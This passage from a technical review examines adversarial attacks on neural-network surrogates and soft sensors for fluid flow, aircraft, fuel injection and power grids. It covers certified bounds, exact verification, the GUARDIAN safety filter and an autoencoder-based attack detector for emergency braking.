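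One of their theorems states that as a surrogate becomes more accurate, both in its values and in its sensitivities, its response to an attack approaches that of the simulator. They read this as proof that accuracy brings vulnerability, but their measure would count even a perfect surrogate, which has no error, as vulnerable. If a 12% faster inflow raises the velocities throughout the channel by 12%, a perfect surrogate fails a test with a 10% threshold. At that threshold, a single change succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases.

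The percentages are also hard to convert to physical units. Successful attacks changed the predicted pressures by 51% to 73% on average, although all the pressures in the training data lie within 4% of one another. Roy and colleagues probably computed these errors on outputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where a percentage depends on which pressure maps to zero. They also warn of displaced hotspots and false thermal margins, but they evaluate only pressure and velocity and set no operating limit.

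Some indirect evidence suggests that S-DeepONet was wrong. Single changes that had succeeded against it worked again in 83% of cases, but they moved the other three surrogates past the threshold in only 2% to 6%. All four are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, so when a change strongly affects only one of them, that one is probably wrong. The other transfer results look less reliable. Changes that had succeeded against MIMONet worked only 12.5% of the time when applied to it again.

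Running the simulator would have settled the question in a reasonable time. The 94.5% success rate corresponds to 293 inputs, and simulating them all would take about a fifth of the computing time used for the original 1,546 simulations. But using the simulator during the search would take a year and a half for a single attack, with 18,000 runs at 45 minutes each. Parker could include the true answer in the search because the equations for 14 buses are quick to solve.

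### A follow-up that recomputed the truth

Three of the same researchers ran this check on a simpler problem in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026). They trained surrogates for Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow. The input is a starting curve given at 64 points, and the attacker adds a smooth bump about 20 points wide. A simulator computes the true solution for each changed curve.

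They compared five ways to use 600 simulations for training. Two use active learning, which searches for input perturbations that cause large errors, runs the simulator on the perturbed inputs, and adds the results to the training data. Denoising means placing a small autoencoder in front of the surrogate to smooth its input.

| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
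| Random bumps added | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth curves, with denoising | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning, with denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The attack raised the first surrogate's error almost fourfold, and this time the error is real. Adding random bumps to the training data removed 63% of it, so a large part of the weakness came from the lack of bumps in the original data. The same may be true of the heat exchanger surrogates, whose training data contained no spikes.

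Active learning trains the surrogate on each changed input together with the simulator's output for that input, so the surrogate learns to respond correctly to the change. The adversarial training in the wind study instead paired each changed input with the output for the original input.

The last row of the table cannot describe a worst case. The attacker may add a bump of zero height, so the largest error under attack cannot be smaller than the clean error on the same inputs. Either the search missed the worst bumps or the two averages come from different inputs.

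The follow-up also claims that small perturbations barely change the true solution, but the largest bumps are 30% to 60% as high as the original curve's typical peak. And if the true solution barely changed, the old answers would have worked almost as well for training.

### Testing with physical rules instead of a simulator

In *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) had no simulator to run. They tested two networks trained on flight measurements from the aircraft maker Bombardier. One predicts the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and was trained on 1,338 steady flight conditions. The other predicts the temperature of the wing's leading edge while hot air keeps it free of ice. It was trained on only 90 conditions, because each required the pilot to hold steady flight for up to tens of minutes.

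Engineers know how these outputs should respond even without an exact value. A heavier or slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack. If a change in the inputs should raise the output, the size of the violation is

f(x) − f(x̂)

where x̂ is the changed input, and the test fails if this exceeds a tolerance set by the engineers. Suppose the model predicts 5.0° for one flight and 4.2° for a heavier, slower one. With a tolerance of 0.5°, the drop of 0.8° is a violation. A second type of test changes the inputs only within the sensors' tolerances and requires the output to stay almost constant.

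An operating range again bounds the inputs, but it limits combinations of values as well as single values. For instance, the flight envelope limits the airspeed at each altitude, and a test input outside the envelope is not valid.

Ben Braiek and colleagues compared three searches with equal numbers of candidates. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves towards the best point it has found and the best point found by any candidate. From about 100,000 candidates on test data, the swarm found 2,828 violations in the angle-of-attack model, compared with 340 for random sampling and 209 for a genetic algorithm. For the wing temperature, the swarm found 400, random sampling 9 and the genetic algorithm 12. Guided search can therefore find many more violations than random sampling, but it doesn't always. The counts do not measure how much of the flight envelope is affected, since the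 swarm tends to return to the same places. Before duplicates were removed, 82% of its wing temperature violations were repeats.

A rule of this kind can reveal an error but not its size. For example, the rule that colder outside air must make the wing colder can't be used to tell whether the wing drops below freezing. Because the rule compares two predictions, the error may also be in the original one. The engineers added that the rules hold only for fairly small changes, because large combined changes can have effects the rules leave out.

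Retraining with a penalty for violations removed 78% to 85% of them in the angle-of-attack model and at least 99% in the wing temperature model. Ben Braiek and colleagues measured this by rechecking the violations they had already found, and did not search the retrained models for new ones. The published pseudocode calculates the penalty but then adds the ordinary loss a second time in its place, so anyone who implements it as written will leave the penalty out of training.

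The effect on accuracy depended on which violations were used in training. Training on those from the swarm doubled the typical error in the angle of attack from 0.5° to 1.0°, while training on the much smaller set from the genetic algorithm reduced it to 0.44°. For some purposes, the engineers would still prefer the model with the 1.0° error, because its predictions follow the physics and those of the model with the 0.5° error often do not.

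## Fuel-injection estimates and safety filters: proving that a limit holds

The attacks described so far search for a harmful perturbation. Finding one shows that the worst case within the budget is at least as bad as the harm it causes. If the search fails, the limit is still unproven, because another method might succeed.

A certified bound is a calculated upper bound on the worst case, so no perturbation within the budget can push the prediction above it. Suppose the best known attack raises a prediction to 88.6 and the certified bound is 90. The attack crosses an operating limit of 88, and no perturbation within the budget can cross a limit of 91. For a limit of 89.5, it would take a stronger attack or a tighter bound to determine whether the limit can be crossed.

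### Interval bounds and exact search on a small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 80 + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂)

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With both inputs at 1, the clean prediction is 88. Each input may change by up to 0.1, and the limit on the prediction is 89.5.

Interval bounds carry the range of each input through the network one layer at a time. Both inputs run from 0.9 to 1.1, so 2x₁ − x₂ is at most 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, and −x₁ + 3x₂ is at most −0.9 + 3.3 = 2.4. The output is therefore at most 80 + 5.2 + 4.8 = 90.0. This bound is too high to prove that the prediction stays below 89.5.

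The bound is loose because no input reaches both maxima, since 1.3 requires x₂ = 0.9 and 2.4 requires x₂ = 1.1. Both hidden units stay positive over the whole range, so the network equals the linear function 80 + 6x₁ + 2x₂ there. Its maximum is 88.8, at x = (1.1, 1.1). An exact method finds this value and proves that the limit holds.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how this looseness grows with depth. Replacing some of the tighter bounds inside image classifiers with interval bounds moved the final bounds by 2.5 to 5.6 in networks with four layers of 256 units, and by about 750 or more in one with six layers.

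The tighter bounds came from CROWN, a method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the original inputs. CROWN accounts for both hidden units depending on the same x₂, so it also gives 88.8 in the small example. It becomes inexact when a unit is unstable, meaning its input can be positive or negative within the budget.

If the budget in the example rises to 0.5, the first unit's input runs from −0.5 to 2.5. CROWN then replaces the bent ReLU curve with a straight line from 0 at −0.5 to 2.5 at 2.5. The line lies above the curve between those points, and this error carries through to the output.

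| Budget | Interval bound | Linear bound (CROWN) | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| 0.5 | 98.0 | 92.7 | 92.0 |

With a budget of 0.5 and a limit of 92.5, only an exact method can prove safety. Mixed-integer search does this by giving each unit a switch r, which is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, its output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·r and a ≤ z − l(1 − r)

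Setting r = 1 forces a to equal z, and r = 0 forces a to equal zero. In the example, l is −0.5 and u is 2.5. With the first unit on, the network's output is 80 + 6x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most 92.0. With the unit off, the output is 80 − 2x₁ + 6x₂, which is at most 88.0. Both maximums are below 92.5, which completes the proof.

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could give about a billion. Solvers avoid checking most of these individually by using branch and bound, which calculates a bound for a group of cases and discards the group if the bound is below the limit. Solvers can also split the input ranges into smaller pieces, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses splits on hidden units instead because the number of input pieces grows too quickly when a model has many inputs.

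### A guaranteed error for injected fuel

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies both kinds of bound to a regression model for engines. The model is a virtual sensor, also called a soft sensor, that estimates how much fuel enters the engine in a given interval, using a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it has to fit on an engine controller.

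Wong and colleagues based the budget on the noise they saw in the sensors. Each reading in the series may change by 1% of its range, and the single reading by 0.1%. They consider a deliberate attack on such a sensor unlikely, and want a performance specification that states a limit on the error for all noise within these tolerances.

Their training method calculates a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the output for each training example. It gets them from the dual of the attacker's maximisation problem, a related problem in which any valid solution gives an upper bound on the true maximum. The method therefore doesn't have to solve the problem exactly, which makes it fast enough to use throughout training. Training then minimises the average of

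max{(ℓ − y)², (u − y)²}

where y is the true value. Suppose y is 0.50, the clean prediction is 0.51, and the bounds are 0.47 and 0.56. The ordinary squared error is 0.0001, but this loss is 0.0036, so training also has to bring the bounds closer together. Adversarial training uses the largest error that an attack happens to find, which may be too small. This loss can only overstate the worst case.

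The table gives the mean relative error on 1,000 test examples. The PGD attack took ten steps. Mixed-integer search produced the exact worst case, and the faster dual method produced the certified bound.

| Training | No perturbation | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
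| Provably robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Robust for large injections only | 6.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 38.8% |

In every row, the exact worst case lies between the PGD attack's result and the certified bound. PGD came within two percentage points of the exact value, so it estimated the worst case well on this small network, but only the exact calculation could confirm that. Random noise greatly underestimated the worst case, raising the ordinary model's error by about two points, while the worst perturbation raised it by 39.

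For the provably robust model, the attack's result and the certified bound differ by less than half a point. A fast bound is therefore almost as informative as an exact search when the model has been trained to have tight bounds. The same bound overstates the ordinary model's worst case by 4.5 points.

The robust model raises the ordinary error from 6.6% to 10.8%. If the other readings have random noise, it has the lower average error only when worst-case perturbations affect more than about 7% of readings.

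Small injections account for much of the average, because relative error divides by the true quantity. The ordinary model's worst-case error is 125% for injections below a fifth of the maximum and 15% for those above four fifths. Large injections often matter more in practice, so Wong and colleagues also trained a model to be robust only for quantities from 0.6 to 1.0 of the maximum. Its loss weights the ordinary error on all the data by 0.8 and the worst-case error on the large injections by 0.2.

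For these large injections, the targeted model has an ordinary error of 3% and a worst-case error of 10.7%, compared with 2.7% and 17.8% for the model with ordinary training. For the smallest injections, the targeted model's worst-case error is still 107%. An engineer who knows which part of the output range contains the operating limit can therefore get much of the protection in that part with little loss of accuracy.

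The 10.7% that Wong and colleagues describe as the maximum error is an average of the worst cases for many test examples, so individual estimates can have larger errors. Checking an operating limit requires the bounds for each estimate. If a prediction of 0.70 has bounds of 0.66 and 0.75, no permitted noise can push it over a limit of 0.80, but noise might push it over a limit of 0.72.

The figures also cover only the test examples, so a new set of readings needs its own bounds. The exact search took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 examples, or about a second each. That is acceptable before deployment but too slow for an engine that injects fuel many times a second.

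### How large a network can engineers verify?

The exact method becomes slow well before networks reach the size of modern image models. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used mixed-integer search on classifiers that label the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. They explain that the same method extends to regression, for example by calculating the lowest and highest stability margin a network can predict over a range of inputs, but they did not test this.

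Removing weights shortened their solving times the most. They set the smallest 80% of the weights to zero in stages and retrained the network after each stage. On the larger grid, the solver then took 22 seconds on a problem it had previously not finished after 50 minutes. Test accuracy fell by half a percentage point on the smaller grid and did not fall on the larger one. The proof applies only to the reduced network, so the operator has to use that one.

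| Network | Size | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel sensor | 32 hidden units | Mixed-integer | About 1 second per input |
| 9-bus grid | 150 hidden units | Mixed-integer | 5.5 seconds on average |
| 9-bus grid, 80% of weights removed | 150 hidden units | Mixed-integer | 0.3 seconds on average |
| 162-bus grid | 400 hidden units | Mixed-integer | No answer after 50 minutes |
| 162-bus grid, 80% of weights removed | 400 hidden units | Mixed-integer | 22 seconds |
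| Image classifier | Up to 3.8 million parameters | Linear bounds with branching | One property proved |

The hardware and the property to be proved differ between rows, so the times show only the general trend. The result in the last row comes from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who split the classifier's weights across two graphics processors. Memory was the main obstacle. Once branching begins, the adjustable slopes stored for each hidden unit take up more memory than the weights do.

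The annual competition for verification tools gives the best picture of current practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer search only for smaller networks.

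The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools could attempt a problem of this size, but that does not mean any of them solved it. Some of the network's tasks let only a single pixel change, which makes them much easier than the parameter count suggests. Difficulty depends more on the number of unstable hidden units than on the total, and few units are unstable when the budget is small.

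Even networks trained to have tight bounds can be hard to verify completely. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such image classifiers with α,β-CROWN. With 1,000 seconds per property, the tool returned no result for 5% of the 60,000 properties overall and 14% of those for the worst network.

Several of the competition's tasks concern regression. Three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. In one of their specifications, 2 to 16 of these values can change by 5% to 40%. Other networks, with up to 680,000 parameters, predict how to run a power grid. The tools have to prove that a change in demand cannot make the predicted solution break voltage or line limits by more than a set tolerance. The proposers chose budgets at which a simple PGD attack finds no violation, which doesn't prove that none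 exists.

An exact proof is therefore easily achievable for a soft sensor with a few dozen hidden units, and may be achievable for one with a few hundred if most of its weights are zero. For larger regression models, a proof is realistic mainly when the budget is small or training has kept the bounds tight.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof holds only for the chosen budget. In the small network, the maximum prediction rises by 0.8 for every 0.1 added to the budget, so it stays below 89.5 only for budgets below 0.1875 and reaches 89.6 at 0.2. Likewise, the fuel sensor's guarantee covers noise of 1% but not drift of 2%.

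The proof also holds only for the chosen norm. The small network is safe when both inputs change by up to 0.1, but a single faulty reading that raises x₁ by 0.3 takes the prediction to 89.8. An engineer who expects one sensor to fail badly needs a proof with an L0 budget and a cap on the size of the change.

A budget that treats each input separately may allow combinations that cannot occur. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added the rule that generation must equal demand, which made the proven results more realistic. For the larger grid, they calculated how far generation could rise from zero before the network classified any state as safe. This was 59.4% of the input range without the rule and 65.2% with it, compared with 66.2% for the grid itself. The rule is appropriate for real changes in the grid, but falsified readings don't have to obey it. A proof that relies on the rule therefore protects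 against falsified readings only if a separate monitor rejects those in which generation doesn't equal demand.

Finally, the specification has to be correct. For the smaller grid, the solver proved that the reduced network classified every state within 32.7% of zero load and generation as safe. Dense sampling of the real safety rules put the edge of the safe region at 31.7%. The proof was valid, but the network classified some unsafe states as safe.

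The verification software can also contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and it includes tasks with known answers to catch faulty tools. Rounding can make results unreliable near a limit. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a numerical tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be right. The 2026 rules let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the specification without any tolerance. If a proof leaves a margin of a few millionths below an operating limit, the result is still best treated as undecided.

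### GUARDIAN: correcting the control action

A proof on test data cannot cover camera images outside that data. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates the bounds while the system is running and uses them to decide whether a control command is safe. It protects systems in which a neural network estimates the state, such as a vehicle's position, from camera images or other measurements. The operating limit applies to the true state, not the network's output.

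At each time step, the system receives an observation in which an attacker may have changed each value by up to ε. The true observation must lie within ε of the received one, so the method doesn't require the clean input. CROWN calculates the lowest and highest estimates the network could give for any observation in that range. Rober and colleagues widen this interval by the network's largest ordinary error. The true state must lie in the widened interval, which they call X̄.

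A safety filter then checks the controller's command u. It uses a function V that Rober and colleagues compute in advance with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. This method treats control as a game in which disturbances try to push the system past its limits and the controller tries to prevent it. V is zero or more for states from which the controller can always stay within the limits, and negative for the rest. The filter calculates

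Φ(u) = the lowest V of the next state, over all states in X̄ and all disturbances

The filter passes the command through unchanged if Φ(u) is zero or more. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the one that gives the highest Φ.

Suppose a camera-based estimate puts an aircraft 8.0 metres from the centre of a runway whose edge is at 10 metres. CROWN gives a range of 7.1 to 9.2 metres, and the ordinary error is 0.5 metres, so the aircraft could be 6.6 to 9.7 metres out. An ordinary filter that uses only the 8.0-metre estimate might let the aircraft continue outwards, while GUARDIAN would turn it back.

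#### Three simulated tests

The main test uses a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. The network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and PGD changes each pixel by up to 0.021. The attack drove the aircraft off the runway when there was no filter, but GUARDIAN kept it on. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter responded with a full turn to the right, which was safe for every position the aircraft could really have been in. The calculation took 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

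Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the calculated bounds, and all of them stayed on the runway. The paths come from the observations and commands of one attacked run, so they check the reasoning about possible states rather than test 100,000 different attacks.

In the second test, a vehicle estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks and must stay within a 10 by 10 metre square. Across 20 sample paths for each of two landmark layouts, an ordinary reachability filter let some attacked vehicles leave the square, while GUARDIAN kept all of them inside. One layout places most of the landmarks along a diagonal, which makes the estimates easier to disturb in some places. The calculated bounds widened there, and GUARDIAN became more conservative without special adjustment.

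The third test compares GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, another common way to enforce limits. The system has a single state variable, and a formula replaces the trained network. At a budget of 0.1, one of the three filters let the system exceed the limit, and the other two kept it further from the limit than GUARDIAN did. GUARDIAN still worked at a budget of 0.2, where all three had trouble. However, those filters were not designed for adversarial attacks, and a test on such a simple system is weak evidence of how they would compare with GUARDIAN on a real vehicle.

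#### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof requires that near the edge of the safe region, the same direction of control is safe for every possible state. Engineers can check this in advance. The proof also requires the range of possible states to be small enough, which the system has to check as it runs. If an attack is so strong that the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, no single turn is safe in both cases. Rober and colleagues don't describe what the system should do when this check fails.

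The proof covers systems with one control input. The vehicle in the landmark test has two, but its motion splits into two separate problems with one input each. The proof also requires that the system start in a safe state and that its dynamics and the largest possible disturbance be known.

The weakest assumption may be the limit on the network's ordinary error. CROWN bounds how far the estimate can move when the pixels change, but it does not show whether the original estimate was right. Rober and colleagues say engineers can determine this error by calibration after training. In rain, or on a runway with different markings, the error could be larger than in the calibration data, and the true state could lie outside X̄.

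Computing V usually requires a grid over all possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The aircraft has three state variables and the vehicle has four. Larger systems would need approximate methods, which Rober and colleagues leave to future work.

### A detector for distance estimates

A detector looks for signs of an attack instead of bounding its effect. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents one for an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A network uses camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller uses the estimate to brake from 90–100 km/h and stop 1 to 3 metres short of the car. The attack uses one gradient-sign step to move the estimate towards 100 metres. In a published example,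 it caused an error of almost 20 metres and a collision.

The detector combines the distance estimate with an autoencoder, so the reconstructed image also depends on the estimated distance. If an attack makes a nearby car seem far away, the reconstruction shows a distant car and doesn't match the camera image.

For each frame, the detector generates several slightly different reconstructions and measures how far each is from the image. For each difference, it calculates a p-value, the share of a set of normal images with a difference at least as large. Many small p-values raise a running score, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. The score builds up over several frames so that one odd image does not trigger the alarm.

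Cai and colleagues tested six settings on 100 normal and 100 attacked drives and found no false alarms or misses. The average delay was between one and nine frames. Zero misses in 100 attacked drives is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. If the normal drives all lasted about seven seconds, like the published one, they total only about 12 minutes of driving.

During a nine-frame delay, a car at 95 km/h travels about 12 metres while the controller still acts on the wrong distance. The simulation stopped at each alarm, so the tests do not show whether the car could still have braked in time. Two of the six settings use 20 reconstructions per frame, which take 76 milliseconds on the test hardware. A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, so those settings could not keep up.

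The statistical theory behind the detector concerns false alarms. If a frame is normal and the p-values are independent, small p-values should be rare. This holds only approximately, because all the reconstructions come from the same frame and anything unusual in it affects them all. The theory sets no limit on how often the detector misses an attack, or on how wrong the distance estimate can be when no alarm goes off.

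An attacker who knows the detector could look for a perturbation that increases the distance estimate while keeping the reconstruction close to the image. A single gradient-sign step does not optimize for both, and Cai and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.
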